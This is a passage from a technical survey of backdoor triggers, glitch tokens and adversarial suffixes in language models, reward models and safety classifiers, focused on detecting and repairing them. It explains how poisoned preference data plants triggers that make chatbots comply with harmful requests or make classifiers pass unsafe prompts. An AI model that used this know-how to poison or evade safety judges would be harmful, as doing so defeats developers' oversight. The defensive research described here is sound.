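In these constructions the attacker can build the function directly or tamper with the randomness of training. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who can only insert mislabelled examples into the training data has much less power. If training on m labelled examples installs a trigger rule in a model, then the training procedure has learned that rule from m examples. A defender with m labelled examples from the same distribution can run the same procedure and use the resulting model to recognise triggers. So poisoning cannot install a rule that is too hard to learn. The result extends to poisoned preference pairs that reach a language model through a reward model.

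Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two trigger rules of the same form that depended on a secret key. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together when the key was a single secret position, but both stayed at chance when recovering the key amounted to solving a hard cryptographic problem.

So a developer who trains a judge on purchased preference data is in a better position than one who downloads a finished judge from a stranger. But Kaneko's theorem assumes the defender already has labelled examples of the trigger. It doesn't provide a way to detect a backdoor or find the first example, and finding a trigger of three exact tokens through random queries would take decades.

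## Experiments with planted backdoor triggers

In theory, a trigger has almost no average sensitivity, and some backdoors are impossible to find. The triggers that researchers have planted in real models are less precise. A planted backdoor is the easiest of the five failures to measure because the researchers know the exact trigger. They can add it to a text, remove it, or delete half of it, and count how often the model fails each time.

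*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a harmless example of a backdoor. A small language model learns to name capital cities correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. The researchers then add training examples in which a short phrase comes before the question and the model agrees with whatever the user suggested. After training, the model still answers ordinary questions correctly but accepts any wrong suggestion that follows the phrase. The attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts on which the model does what the attacker wanted, and it is close to 1 for a working backdoor. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary prompts that the model gets right. It was about 0.88 here, and a stealthy backdoor leaves it unchanged.

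The texts can also come in exact pairs. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) used 100 prompts that contained a trigger and made the clean set by deleting the trigger from each one. The prompts in each pair are otherwise identical, so the trigger must cause any difference in behaviour. The edit distance between the failing prompt and its clean counterpart is also known in advance.

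But the researcher also chose the trigger, usually a rare word or an odd string, and trained the model on far more examples of it than would occur by accident. A planted trigger alone therefore can't show whether unplanted failures behave the same way. Some of the experiments below address that question, and their results are mixed.

### Triggers planted through preference data

Researchers have backdoored both reward models and preference-trained language models by poisoning the comparison data (reviewed in *SAFER*, 2025).

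*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) examines a backdoored reward model with 7 billion parameters, trained on data that was 10% poisoned. The trigger is a single word placed after the user's question. For example, when asked which US state produces the most peaches, the reward model correctly scores "California" above "Georgia", but with the trigger added, it scores "Georgia" higher. The correct ranking hasn't changed, so the reward model is over-sharp, and the text it fails on is one word away from the text it scores correctly.

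*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a public contest to find planted triggers. The organisers trained five copies of Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter language model, to be harmless chatbots. They poisoned 25% of the preference data, using a different secret string for each copy. Adding the string to a request made the chatbot comply with harmful instructions. For each model, contestants had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made its answers as harmful as possible. A clean reward model scored the answers, giving higher scores to safer ones, so the contest measured failures in the chatbots rather than in the reward model.

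The contest received 12 valid submissions. The average scores on the private test questions were:

| Model | No string | Planted string | Best submitted string |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.74 | −12.02 | −6.98 |
| 2 | 2.50 | −7.14 | −6.97 |
| 3 | 1.86 | −5.88 | −5.65 |
| 4 | 3.18 | −5.18 | −7.09 |
| 5 | 1.77 | −7.52 | −7.33 |

One contestant recovered the exact trigger for model 4 and all but the final punctuation mark of the trigger for model 5. The incomplete trigger lowered the score by 9.09 points and the full one lowered it by 9.29, so omitting one character reduced the effect by only 2%.

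The best string for model 4 worked better than the planted trigger and shared no tokens with it, so it was an adversarial suffix found in a model that also had a backdoor. It may have activated the planted behaviour through another route or exploited a weakness the model would have had anyway. Part of any odd string's effect is unrelated to the trigger. In the organisers' own trials, random strings lowered model 1's average score from 2.78 to −0.50 but barely affected model 2.

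The contestants couldn't realistically find an exact string of five or more tokens by random guessing, so they used the reward model's graded score to tell when a guess was improving. The two best teams also compared the models' token embeddings. All five models started from the same base, and each trigger appeared in only one model's training data, so its tokens tended to have unusual embeddings in that model. For four of the models, this reduced about 32,000 tokens to between 33 and 62 candidates. The method measures the distance between two models' embeddings of the same token, not between two texts. It also requires models trained from the same base with different poisoning, which someone who downloads a single judge won't have. The 25% poisoning rate probably helped too. Rando and colleagues mention that 5% is enough for a successful attack, and leave open whether the winning methods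 would work at lower rates.

### Steady predictions around triggered images

The distance between a failing input and its counterpart doesn't measure how far the failure extends. In *Backdoor Smoothing*, Grosse, Lee and colleagues (2020) measured that extent directly in image classifiers. They trained networks on two standard datasets of small images, one of clothes and one of animals and vehicles. They stamped a small pattern onto the lower right corner of some training images and gave those images the wrong label.

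One might expect such a failure to be narrow. A picture of a dog with a stamp in the corner is still almost identical to other pictures of dogs, so a little noise ought to push the network back to the right answer. To test this, the researchers made 250 copies of each test image, added different random noise to each copy, and had the network classify all of them. If p_k is the share of copies that the network puts in class k, then

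W(x) = −Σ p_k log p_k.

W is the entropy of the predictions around x. If all 250 copies land in the same class, W is 0. If 200 land in one class and 50 in another, W is about 0.50 with natural logarithms, and an even spread over ten classes gives 2.30. The researchers used 250 copies because larger samples barely changed the result.

W was lower around images with a working trigger than around clean ones, so the network's predictions were steadier where it was wrong. A stamp that the network had never seen in training did not lower W. W was also lower for backdoors that worked more reliably. Its correlation with the backdoor's success rate was −0.77 on the animals and vehicles and −0.58 on the clothes. This is probably because a network that has learned the trigger well ignores the rest of the picture, and the stamp stays recognisable when noise blurs everything else.

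Removing the trigger stamp from an image restores the right answer, but changes elsewhere in the image have almost no effect. A failure can therefore be close to an input the model handles correctly and still extend over a wide range of inputs.

But steady predictions don't prove that anyone planted a trigger. Grosse and colleagues also used a defence called Neural Cleanse, which constructs a small pattern for each class that pushes every image into that class. These patterns produced steady predictions too, even in networks without a backdoor. Steady predictions are therefore a sign only that some pattern overrides the rest of the input. This suggests that some unplanted failures are as wide as planted ones, but these patterns came from an algorithm designed to force a single answer. The results for universal perturbations, which cause errors on many images without forcing them all into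 one class, were inconclusive.

### Partial triggers and near matches

Random pixel noise leaves a trigger stamped on an image recognizable, but a random edit to a sentence might delete the trigger. For text, it therefore makes sense to measure separately how much of the trigger can change before it stops working.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) tested how language models respond to parts of a backdoor trigger. The models answered normally unless a five-token tag came before the prompt, which made them repeat one hostile sentence. The researchers drew random subsets of the tag's tokens, 100 of each size, and put them before new prompts. In the smallest model, which has 270 million parameters, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time, and one of the tag's punctuation marks was enough by itself. Models based on Llama-3.1-8B, with 8 billion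 parameters, often repeated the hostile sentence when given three or more of the tokens. Those based on Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, were less tolerant of missing tokens. The researchers found no clear link between this tolerance and model size or training method.

Partial triggers make random search far easier. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and random texts of 100 tokens, a tester would need about 3 × 10²¹ texts to hit an exact five-token trigger. If each of the five tokens works half the time on its own, about 200 texts are enough. (This assumes that a token works anywhere in a random text, while the experiment only placed tokens before the prompt.)

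A trigger's position in the prompt may not matter much. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that moving the trigger had little effect, and that words the attacker had not used in training also produced harmful answers.

Such alternative words are weak evidence unless random words fail to have the same effect. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) inserted thousands of random tokens into harmful requests to a poisoned Llama-3.1-8B, and the median token got the model to comply with 53% of the requests. A replacement word that works half the time in such a model may therefore have nothing to do with the trigger.

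*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026), a single-author preprint, reports the most detailed measurements on a judge. Lelle planted a trigger in a small classifier that labels prompts as benign or as attempts to hijack a language model. The trigger was a citation of one internet standard. Citations of other standards in the same series also worked, with an average success rate of 96%, but citations with the same layout from other organisations averaged only 17%. The classifier seems to have learned the name of the series rather than the general form of a citation.

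The width changed with the base model and the trigger. In a classifier built on a different language model, the first word of the same citation, a common word, was the decisive part. Phrases that began with that word succeeded 90% of the time, and other phrases 5%. A longer trigger made of everyday words still worked after some substitutions but not after a change of capitals, and no other kind of phrase that Lelle tried worked in its place. A tester therefore can't infer the width of a trigger from its wording alone.

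### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026 Microsoft presented a scanner that uses this tolerance. Given the files of an openly available language model, it tries to reconstruct a trigger without knowing the trigger or its effect. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe four steps:

1. Get the model to leak its training data. Poisoned models memorise the poisoning examples especially well. The scanner gives the model only the formatting marks that normally precede a user's message, lets it continue from there, and repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token.
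2. Look for repeated strings. The scanner groups similar outputs and keeps strings that occur in at least a third of a group. The candidates come from the largest group.
3. Put pieces of these strings before ordinary prompts and rank them by their effect on the model's attention and output.
4. Test the ten best candidates. The scanner flags the model if one of them makes its answers to unrelated questions much more alike, or at least doubles the share of insecure code that it writes.

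For the first step, the researchers compared 6,120 outputs from 12 poisoned Phi-4-mini models with the training data. The training examples that the models most often reproduced closely all contained the trigger. On average, the trigger appeared in the leaked text of 42% to 95% of outputs, depending on the model and task.

The third step ranks candidates by combining three signals. The first is an attention pattern found in poisoned models, where the trigger's tokens attend to one another but the prompt's tokens attend little to them, as if the model processed the trigger separately. The second is a fall in the entropy of the next token, calculated with the same formula as for W but using the model's predicted probability for each possible next token. The third is how unlikely the model's normal answer becomes when the candidate is present. The attention pattern and the fall in entropy were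 clearest when the trigger led to a fixed output. Both were weaker for models that wrote insecure code, since the rest of the prompt still affected what they wrote.

The scanner found 36 of the 41 models with a fixed hostile output and 5 of the 6 with insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models. The original paper confirms the counts of 36 out of 41 and 0 out of 13. Thirteen is a small sample, so a scanner with a true false-positive rate of about 20% would still have a 5% chance of flagging none of them. One clean model came close to the threshold because a harmless phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers very similar.

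In three of the five misses among the fixed-output models, fragments of the hostile sentence ranked above the trigger. In the other two, and in the one miss among the insecure-code models, the method lost the trigger in the second step.

Some successful detections did not recover the exact trigger. In two of the Llama models, the best candidate recognisably shared only a punctuation mark with the tag, yet it worked on every test prompt. For one model that wrote insecure code, the candidate didn't resemble the trigger at all. A developer only needs to know whether to reject the model, so an inexact string is enough.

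These models had unusually conspicuous backdoors. Half of the training examples for the fixed output contained the trigger, and a backdoor planted with fewer examples might leak less. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could also train the model to ignore near matches to the trigger, which would remove the tolerance that helps the scanner.

The study also excludes triggers that vary or depend on context. If the trigger is a topic, the leaked examples may be about the same thing without sharing any string, so the second step would have no common string to recover. Microsoft adds that the scanner works best on fixed outputs and can't examine models available only through an online service.

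The scanner would need some adaptation to work on reward models and safety classifiers. A reward model that outputs only a number can't reproduce its training data. A safety classifier that writes out its label can continue a text, but giving the same answer to many prompts isn't suspicious for a classifier, since every harmless prompt should get "safe". The test prompts would all have to be harmful, so that repeated "safe" verdicts would be wrong. The 47 poisoned models in the study were general language models, so none of this has been tested yet.

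### Triggers set by topic, style or syntax

A trigger doesn't have to be a string. *Rethinking Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes explicit triggers, which are particular characters or sentences, from implicit ones, such as a writing style or sentence structure. *Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses "triggerless" for backdoors that respond to topic, style or syntax, although these have triggers in the sense used here.

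The menu line "The cake contains nuts" can illustrate each kind. Suppose a judge wrongly returns "safe" for the following lines. Edits are counted in words, ignoring punctuation and capitals.

| Trigger | Failing line | Edits from the counterpart | Effect on the average word embedding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The word "marigold" | The marigold cake contains nuts | 1 | Moves a fifth of the way to "marigold" |
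| Archaic style | Behold, this cake hath nuts within | 4 | Moves further, since only two words survive |
| Object placed first | Nuts the cake contains | 2 | None |
| Weddings as a topic | The happy couple will cut a cake full of nuts | 7 | Moves towards wedding words |

The number of edits needed to insert a fixed-string trigger doesn't depend on the length of the text. A style trigger needs more edits in longer texts because every sentence has to change. A syntactic trigger also needs more if whole clauses move, but the average word embedding stays the same.

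The edit distance needed to introduce a topic varies. Adding the word "wedding" to "The cake contains nuts" is enough to introduce the same topic. The longer line in the table also has a much closer counterpart, in which "family" replaces "happy couple". Whether a topic failure is sharp therefore depends on which correctly judged text it is compared with.

Topic triggers can also cover a wide range of meanings. Hughes and colleagues planted a backdoor using several phrases that refer to the same US president. On Llama-3.1-8B, the names of two other presidents also activated the backdoor, with success rates of up to 97%, though they share few or no words with the planted phrases.

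The same team trained chatbots to be negative about one well-known businessman whenever he came up. Across six base models, the attack succeeded 55% to 100% of the time when prompts were about him and at most 3% of the time when they weren't. The prompts contained no added trigger word or phrase. A reward model with a similar backdoor would give low scores to answers about one company and normal scores to everything else.

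Chen and colleagues also describe backdoors that need several triggers at once, sometimes in different parts of the prompt. If there are three trigger words, the failing text is three edits from the same text without them, compared with one edit for a one-word trigger. Removing any one of the three words makes the model behave correctly again.

### What the distances mean for detection

Fixed-string triggers are sharp under edit distance because they add only a few tokens. Under sentence-embedding distance, their sharpness depends on the length of the text, because a few added tokens barely move the average embedding of a long text. A five-token trigger moves the average of a ten-token prompt a third of the way towards the trigger's own average, but it moves that of a 500-token response only 1% of the way. A filter for unusual sentence vectors might therefore catch a trigger in a short question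 but miss it in a long answer.

Because the edit distance is small, methods that change or insert a few tokens at a time are well suited to finding triggers. One option is to delete each token of a suspicious text in turn and see whether the verdict changes. This needs only N extra judgements for a text of N tokens, and it catches any trigger that stops working when it loses one token. It can miss a trigger that still works with a token missing, so the tester should also delete longer stretches. Such a trigger is easier to discover by search, because partial versions of it also work.

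The other option is to try candidate triggers before using the judge. Hughes and colleagues tested this on their collection of about 800 backdoored models, built from six language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Some are safety classifiers whose trigger changes "unsafe" to "safe". For five of the six base models, the strongest backdoor let through 70% to 100% of harmful prompts with the trigger and 0% to 14% without it. For the sixth, Llama-3.1-8B, it let through only 15% with the trigger.

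For each model, the researchers added the planted trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens and inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts. This produced about 3.6 million texts, which would take an hour to process at 1,000 texts per second. The planted trigger had the highest success rate in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and was among the top three in 17.

Because the trigger was on the list from the start, the experiment shows only that a trigger often stands out once someone tries it. That is enough to find single-token triggers, since a tester can try the whole vocabulary. To find a trigger phrase this way, the tester has to guess it or hope that part of it works on its own.

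A high success rate alone doesn't identify a trigger. In one safety classifier, the trigger ranked first, but 97% of the random tokens also changed the label, so its rank was not informative. In another, the trigger ranked 23rd. The first classifier may have learned to react to any odd token in the trigger's position. If so, one edit would be enough to cause the failure, and a very wide range of tokens would work. Hughes and colleagues treat this classifier as easy to fool in general, which they consider a warning sign in itself.

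Gradient-guided searches never recovered a planted trigger and kept finding general-purpose adversarial suffixes instead. The team could distinguish most of these suffixes from the real triggers by measuring how an input affects the link between the model's weights and the behaviour under attack. Planted triggers and suffixes can therefore have the same effect on the output while working differently inside the model, which is a reason not to use one as a substitute for the other.

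Lelle used a much shorter list of phrases and measured their average success rate and the gap between the most successful phrase and the rest. On a set of 34 classifiers, this separated poisoned from clean ones perfectly when the list included phrases similar to the trigger. Without such phrases, it still caught 83% to 87% of the poisoned classifiers with no false alarms. But the gap did not help detect the longer trigger made of everyday words, because a short list works only if the trigger is wide enough for a phrase on the list to activate it, and none was close enough.

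Style and syntax triggers are not sharp under edit distance, except in very short texts. They are probably sharp under the distance between sentence vectors designed to capture meaning, since those vectors should change little when only style or syntax changes, but the studies above did not measure this. If that is right, the natural test is to rewrite each text in plain sentences and compare the verdicts. Trying out tokens is a poor way to look for these triggers because no single token has to be present.

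Texts about a trigger topic usually have different sentence vectors from texts on other subjects, so the failure is smooth under embedding distance. A tester can use those vectors to group labelled texts by topic and check whether the judge's error rate is unusually high for any topic. The tester can also swap names in otherwise identical texts, which keeps the edit distance small. But the list of names must include the right one, and Hughes and colleagues consider their topic attack the stealthiest in the collection because a defender who doesn't already suspect the target has no reason to test for it.

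## Tests of every token in the vocabulary

A judge's vocabulary is finite, so a tester can try every token in it, whereas a tester who suspects a planted topic has to guess which one. Trying every token can find any failure that a single token causes, including unplanted failures from glitch tokens.

### How a token misses its training

Under-trained tokens, like the supplier's product code in the menu example, come from a mismatch between the texts used to build the tokenizer, usually the smaller set, and the texts used to train the model. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, looked for such tokens in 24 open language models and found some in every one.

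A single file can be enough to create an under-trained token. The tokenizer data for StarCoder2, a family of models for writing code, are public, so Land and Bartolo could trace some of its under-trained tokens to their source. Several came from one document that repeats a long string of mock Latin to show how long a Java variable name can be. Others came from a program containing solutions to a Wordle game, sorted by dialect.

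Models that share a tokenizer show how much the match between the two sets of texts matters. Each of these has about 50,000 tokens:

| Model | Tokenizer | Confirmed under-trained tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2's own | 67 |
| GPT-J 6B | Borrowed from GPT-2 | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | Built from the model's own training data | 10 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | Borrowed from GPT-NeoX | 178 |

Byte-pair encoding also leaves fragments in the vocabulary, because it keeps the token from every intermediate merge. The tokenizer of Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from Alibaba, forms "rastructure" as a step toward "Infrastructure". Once the longer token exists, the fragment rarely appears by itself. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *GlitchPatch* that the model handles "Infrastructure" normally but fails on "rastructure".

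### The cost of trying everything

Suppose a judge has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, about the size of Llama 3's, and can process 1,000 short texts per second.

| Candidates | Number | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single tokens | 128,000 | 2 minutes |
| Pairs | 16.4 billion | 190 days |
| Triples | 2.1 quadrillion | 66,000 years |

With a hundred times the hardware, testing every pair would take two days and testing every triple would take 660 years. An exhaustive search is therefore easy for single tokens, takes a lot of compute for pairs and is infeasible for triples.

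These figures assume one prompt, with the candidate always in the same position. A token may cause a failure in one sentence but not in another, so a careful tester would vary both the prompt and the position. With 150 prompts and ten positions in each, testing just the single tokens takes 192 million texts and a little over two days.

A search through token ids also covers some tokens that no user can send. Land and Bartolo call a token unreachable if turning it into text and tokenizing that text gives a different result. Cohere's Command R models have more than 1,400 unreachable emoji tokens. A judge might fail badly on all of them, and no typed message would reveal it.

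### Every one-token answer in ten reward models

Christian and colleagues ran the single-token search on ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, nine of them from the top twenty of a public leaderboard. They used the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as the complete answer, which produced about 1.8 million scores in total.

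The rankings differed considerably, even between models from the same developer. One such model ranked words such as "love", "wonder" and "hope" at the top and words for violence and abuse at the bottom. Another from that developer gave high scores to "freedom" and "opportunity", and its lowest scores went mostly to fragments of program code. Christian and colleagues suggest that the first ranking reflects training for harmlessness and the second reflects training for helpfulness. The choice of base model also explained some of the differences between rankings that the models' leaderboard positions could not.

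The researchers compared the models with people using about 7,500 items from a website where visitors pick which of two things they rank higher. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Ignoring ties, two rankings put a share (1 + τ)/2 of pairs in the same order. The average τ between two reward models was 0.55, so they put about 78% of pairs in the same order. Between a reward model and the website's users it was 0.29, or about 65% of pairs. Part of that gap arises because the users are not a representative sample and saw pictures with the items.

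Common words tended to score higher than rare ones. For the "greatest" question, eight of the ten models showed a statistically significant link between a word's frequency in English and its reward. Positive words are more common, which could explain the link, so Christian and colleagues controlled for how positive each word was. The link remained significant in five models. When they asked about the "worst" thing instead, the link was significant in seven models before the control and eight after. They suspect that the preference for common words comes from the pretrained language models on which the reward models were built, because models trained to predict text assign higher probabilities to frequent words.

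Changing "best" to "worst" alters one word of the prompt but reverses which answers are good. A perfect reward model would therefore give high scores to a different set of words, and the reward models did this only partly. Many tokens scored low on both questions, which is often correct, since a piece of code answers neither. But the models were over-smooth for a few tokens, including "depends" and "impossible", which scored high on both. This is consistent with rewarding non-committal answers whatever the question.

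The wording of the question also affected how finely the models distinguished between answers. When the question asked about the best thing, nine of the ten models' scores differed more between mildly and strongly positive words than between mildly and strongly negative ones. When it asked about the worst thing, five of the ten showed the opposite pattern. A developer who tests a model with only one wording could therefore miss a part of the vocabulary where its scores barely vary.

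Christian and colleagues could not test every longer answer, so they used a gradient-guided search. On the 2-billion-parameter model, the best single token for the "greatest" question scored 4.6. The best two-token answer they found scored 9.0 and the best three-token answer 9.4, so nearly all the gain came with the second token. The two- and three-token answers both combined a positive word with the asterisks that chatbots use for bold type. When they asked about the best thing without requesting one word, a much longer, ungrammatical answer scored only 9.7.

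Unlike the single-token results, these scores aren't known to be the highest possible, because the search covered only a tiny part of the roughly 65 billion pairs that model's vocabulary allows.

### Badly scored or barely trained

The exhaustive rankings contain two kinds of error that need different remedies. In one kind, the reward model has learned something wrong about a common word. Several reward models, for example, gave very low scores to words for minority groups, although these are ordinary English words that any language model has seen many times. Users ranked "Black people" at about 200th on the website's list, while the models ranked it at about 6,600th on average. Christian and colleagues think the low scores come from preference data in which such words appear mostly in rejected responses.

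The judge has learned almost nothing about an under-trained token, so the score could be high or low and could change from one sentence to the next. Training on any ordinary text that contains the token would help, whereas correcting a badly scored word requires preference data in which the word is rated fairly.

A low score doesn't show whether a token is under-trained. The score may also be correct, because nearly every token is a bad answer to "What is the greatest thing ever?" Finding the under-trained tokens requires looking at the weights or using a test with a known right answer.

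### Signs in the weights

Land and Bartolo use the fact that training changes a token's input embedding only if the token appears in the text. The exception is weight decay, a routine step that shrinks the weights slightly at every update. If each update removes a fraction δ and the token never appears, its embedding after T updates is

e_T = (1 − δ)ᵀ · e₀.

With δ = 0.00001 and 500,000 updates, less than 1% of the original length is left. An unusually short embedding is therefore a sign that the model has rarely seen the token. (Some developers apply no weight decay to embeddings, or apply it only to tokens that appear in the current batch. The embeddings of unseen tokens then stay near their starting length, which is usually short anyway.)

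A second sign comes from the output embeddings, the vectors with which a language model calculates the probability of each possible next token. The score of token i is the product e_i · h, where h is the model's last activation. After every prediction, training lowers the scores of all the wrong tokens by moving their vectors a little:

e_i ← e_i − η · p_i · h,

where p_i is the probability the model gave to token i, and η sets the size of the step. For most tokens, there are also occasions when they are the right answer and move towards h. A token that is never right only moves away, so all such tokens drift in roughly the same direction. Land and Bartolo averaged the output embeddings of tokens known to be unused and calculated every other token's cosine distance from that average. They relied on this second sign for models that use the same vectors for input and output, because in those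 models every token's embedding changes all the time.

The signs only produce a ranking, so Land and Bartolo tested the most suspicious 2% of each vocabulary. They gave each model prompts in which the obvious next step was to repeat the token. They counted a token as confirmed if its probability stayed below 1% on every prompt. In most models, the confirmed tokens made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. In Llama 3 8B, they confirmed 556 of the 2,540 tokens they tested.

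Stopping at 2% seems to miss little, since a test of the rest of OLMo's vocabulary found only 16 more such tokens. OLMo's training data are public, so both signs could be compared directly with how often each token appears there. They followed those counts closely, from tokens that never appear to the most common ones.

### Searches by behaviour

Other researchers test what the model does with a token. In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked seven language models to repeat each token, spell it and count its characters. They classed a token as a glitch token if a model failed any of the three tasks, and found 7,895 among the 182,517 tokens in three vocabularies.

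Testing a whole vocabulary typically took more than a week, so they built a faster method, GlitchHunter, based on the observation that glitch tokens lie close together in embedding space. It links each token to its nearest neighbours, divides this network into clusters, and checks each cluster for glitch tokens. It then discards the clean clusters and repeats the process on the others until nothing changes. This needed 73% fewer queries than testing every token. On eight open models, up to 99.4% of the tokens it flagged were real glitch tokens (precision), but it found only 63% of all glitch tokens on average (recall). It would be expected to miss some if they lie outside the clusters.

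*GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) looks for uncertainty instead. When a model can't process a token properly, it tends to spread its prediction over many possible next tokens, which raises the entropy. GlitchMiner searches the vocabulary by using gradients to estimate which nearby tokens in embedding space would raise the entropy further. On ten models from five families, it found glitch tokens more accurately and with fewer queries than earlier methods. The method doesn't depend on glitch tokens having short embeddings or forming one cluster.

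In October 2026, Tang and colleagues went back to testing every token. They used the same three tasks as Li and colleagues, with prompts from *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), on ten open models with vocabularies of 32,000 to 262,000 tokens. Their counts are far higher than Land and Bartolo's:

| Study | What counts as a failure | Share of the vocabulary |
| --- | --- | --- |
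| Land and Bartolo | Almost no chance of repeating the token on any prompt | Usually 0.1–1% |
| Li and colleagues | An error in repeating, spelling or counting | 4.3% |
| Tang and colleagues | An error in repeating | 6.8–9.6% |
| Tang and colleagues | An error in repeating, spelling or counting | 11.9–19.5% |

The table shows how much the number of glitch tokens depends on the definition. It doesn't show that they have become more common, because the models and prompts differ. A model that miscounts the letters in a word may still use the word correctly. Two versions of Llama 3.1 have the same vocabulary, but the one with 8 billion parameters failed on 22,026 tokens and the one with 70 billion on 15,878. Most tokens that fail these tests are probably not under-trained in Land and Bartolo's sense.

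### Same characters, different tokens

Tang and colleagues mainly aimed to repair glitch tokens, but their experiments also provide some of the best evidence that the token itself causes the failure. In one example, the tokenizer turned "fortawesome" into a single glitch token, and the model described a game about building forts. When the user typed "fort awesome", with a space, the model described a library of icons.

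Deleting the merge rule that creates a glitch token can repair it, because the tokenizer then splits the string into smaller, more familiar pieces. On Llama 3.1 8B, this repaired 37% of the glitch tokens but broke 10% of the normal ones, because many normal tokens need the deleted merge. For example, without "rastructure", Qwen's tokenizer can't form "Infrastructure" and splits it into three pieces that the model handles badly.

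GlitchPatch replaces each glitch token in the tokenizer's output with a sequence of normal tokens that spells exactly the same characters, without changing the tokenizer's rules. The developer chooses these sequences in advance by testing several for each glitch token. This repaired 85% of the glitch tokens on average, compared with 25% for a method that corrects activations inside the model.

The replacement also reduced unsafe answers. Tang and colleagues inserted glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests for each model. The models gave unsafe answers to 23.4% of them before the replacement and 6.1% after it. The characters were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from how the text was divided into tokens. Another language model labelled the answers, and its labels agreed with people's 93% of the time. The experiment used the broad definition of a glitch token, so it doesn't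 show how much of the effect came from under-trained tokens.

### Under-trained tokens in judges

None of these studies tests under-trained tokens as a separate group in a reward model or safety classifier. The evidence on how these tokens behave comes from generative models. Christian and colleagues must have scored many such tokens, since two of their ten reward models are based on Llama 3, but their main analysis doesn't separate them from the rest. Their finding on common words suggests that a reward model might score an under-trained token too low, although it rests on a list of English words and may not extend to strings the model has never seen.

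The problem may well carry over to judges, because a judge normally inherits its vocabulary and embeddings from a language model and is then trained on much less data than was used for pretraining. A token missing from the pretraining text is unlikely to appear often in the judge's training data.

A reward model can't repeat a token, and developers usually replace its output embeddings, so some of the detection methods would need changes. Testers could still use the length of the input embeddings and the base model's list of confirmed tokens. For example, they could put each of Llama 3 8B's 556 confirmed tokens into 150 menu lines with known labels and see how often the verdict changes. Scoring these 83,400 texts would take about 83 seconds at 1,000 texts per second.

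The test would also need a control group of tokens that are well trained but equally out of place, because some judges, like one of Hughes and colleagues' safety classifiers, react to almost any odd insertion.

### Near the counterpart and near each other

A text with a glitch token is one token edit from its counterpart. The distance can be even smaller when measured in characters. "Fortawesome" is one space away from a string that the model handles correctly, and GlitchPatch corrects many failures without changing any characters. The failure is also narrow if the edit touches the token, since a space or a capital letter may be enough to produce different tokens.

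In token-embedding space, an under-trained token can be closer to an ordinary token than another ordinary token is. Suppose two ordinary tokens have embeddings of length 1 at right angles to each other. They are √2, or about 1.41, apart, while an under-trained token with an embedding of almost zero length is only about 1 away from either. A filter that looks for large jumps between neighbouring texts would therefore miss the replacement of an ordinary token with an under-trained one. Under-trained tokens can still be found by their distance from each other, which is close to zero because they all lie near the same point, however far they are from ordinary tokens.

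Average sensitivity depends on which texts are averaged. Suppose a judge returned "safe" whenever a text contained any of the 556 tokens, and "unsafe" otherwise. A text of 100 tokens drawn uniformly from Llama 3's vocabulary has about a 35% chance of containing at least one of them. The same calculation as for "marigold" gives an average sensitivity of about 1.1, compared with 0.008 for the single trigger word. But these tokens are by definition nearly absent from a very large sample of ordinary writing, so the sensitivity averaged over menus would be practically zero, and a test set of real menu lines would be unlikely to contain any failures.

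Li and colleagues found that glitch tokens make up 2% to 3% of all tokens in three widely used collections of chats and instructions. This only seems to contradict the previous point, because their definition of a glitch token includes common tokens such as "doesn" that one model or another failed to spell or repeat.

The difference matters to a developer who wants to block glitch tokens before they reach a judge. If 2.2% of tokens are on the longer list and they occur independently, blocking them would reject 89% of ordinary 100-token messages. Blocking only under-trained tokens would reject very few. For the longer list, it makes more sense to split the tokens into familiar pieces, as GlitchPatch does, and let the judge read the message.

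## Search and perturbation experiments on adversarial suffixes

An adversarial suffix is often about 20 tokens long. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 10¹⁰² strings of that length, so nobody can test them all, as one can with single tokens. Automated search still finds strings that change a model's verdict, because it uses the results of earlier attempts to choose what to try next.

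Most experiments with adversarial suffixes use chat models, which fail by complying with a harmful request. A few use safety classifiers, and none of the experiments described below uses a reward model. These experiments allow separate measurements of how far a text with the suffix is from the same text without it, and how much of the suffix has to change before it stops working.

### Long strings that break easily

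An adversarial suffix moves a prompt a large edit distance from the bare request. In *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023), the prompts that attacked the chat model Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, of which the suffix made up 95. Adding the suffix therefore takes about 95 character edits, while turning the request into any other text of the same length takes at most 73. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* that a suffix can be longer than the request itself. Defences that rely on changes being small or inconspicuous therefore don't apply, since the attacker only has to fool a model and doesn't need to hide the string from people.

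Breaking a suffix takes far fewer edits. Robey and colleagues randomly altered characters in suffixes written for Llama 2 and Vicuna, another open chat model. The intact suffixes succeeded 51% of the time on Llama 2 and 98% on Vicuna. Altering nine or ten characters, 10% of a suffix, could bring the success rate below 1%.

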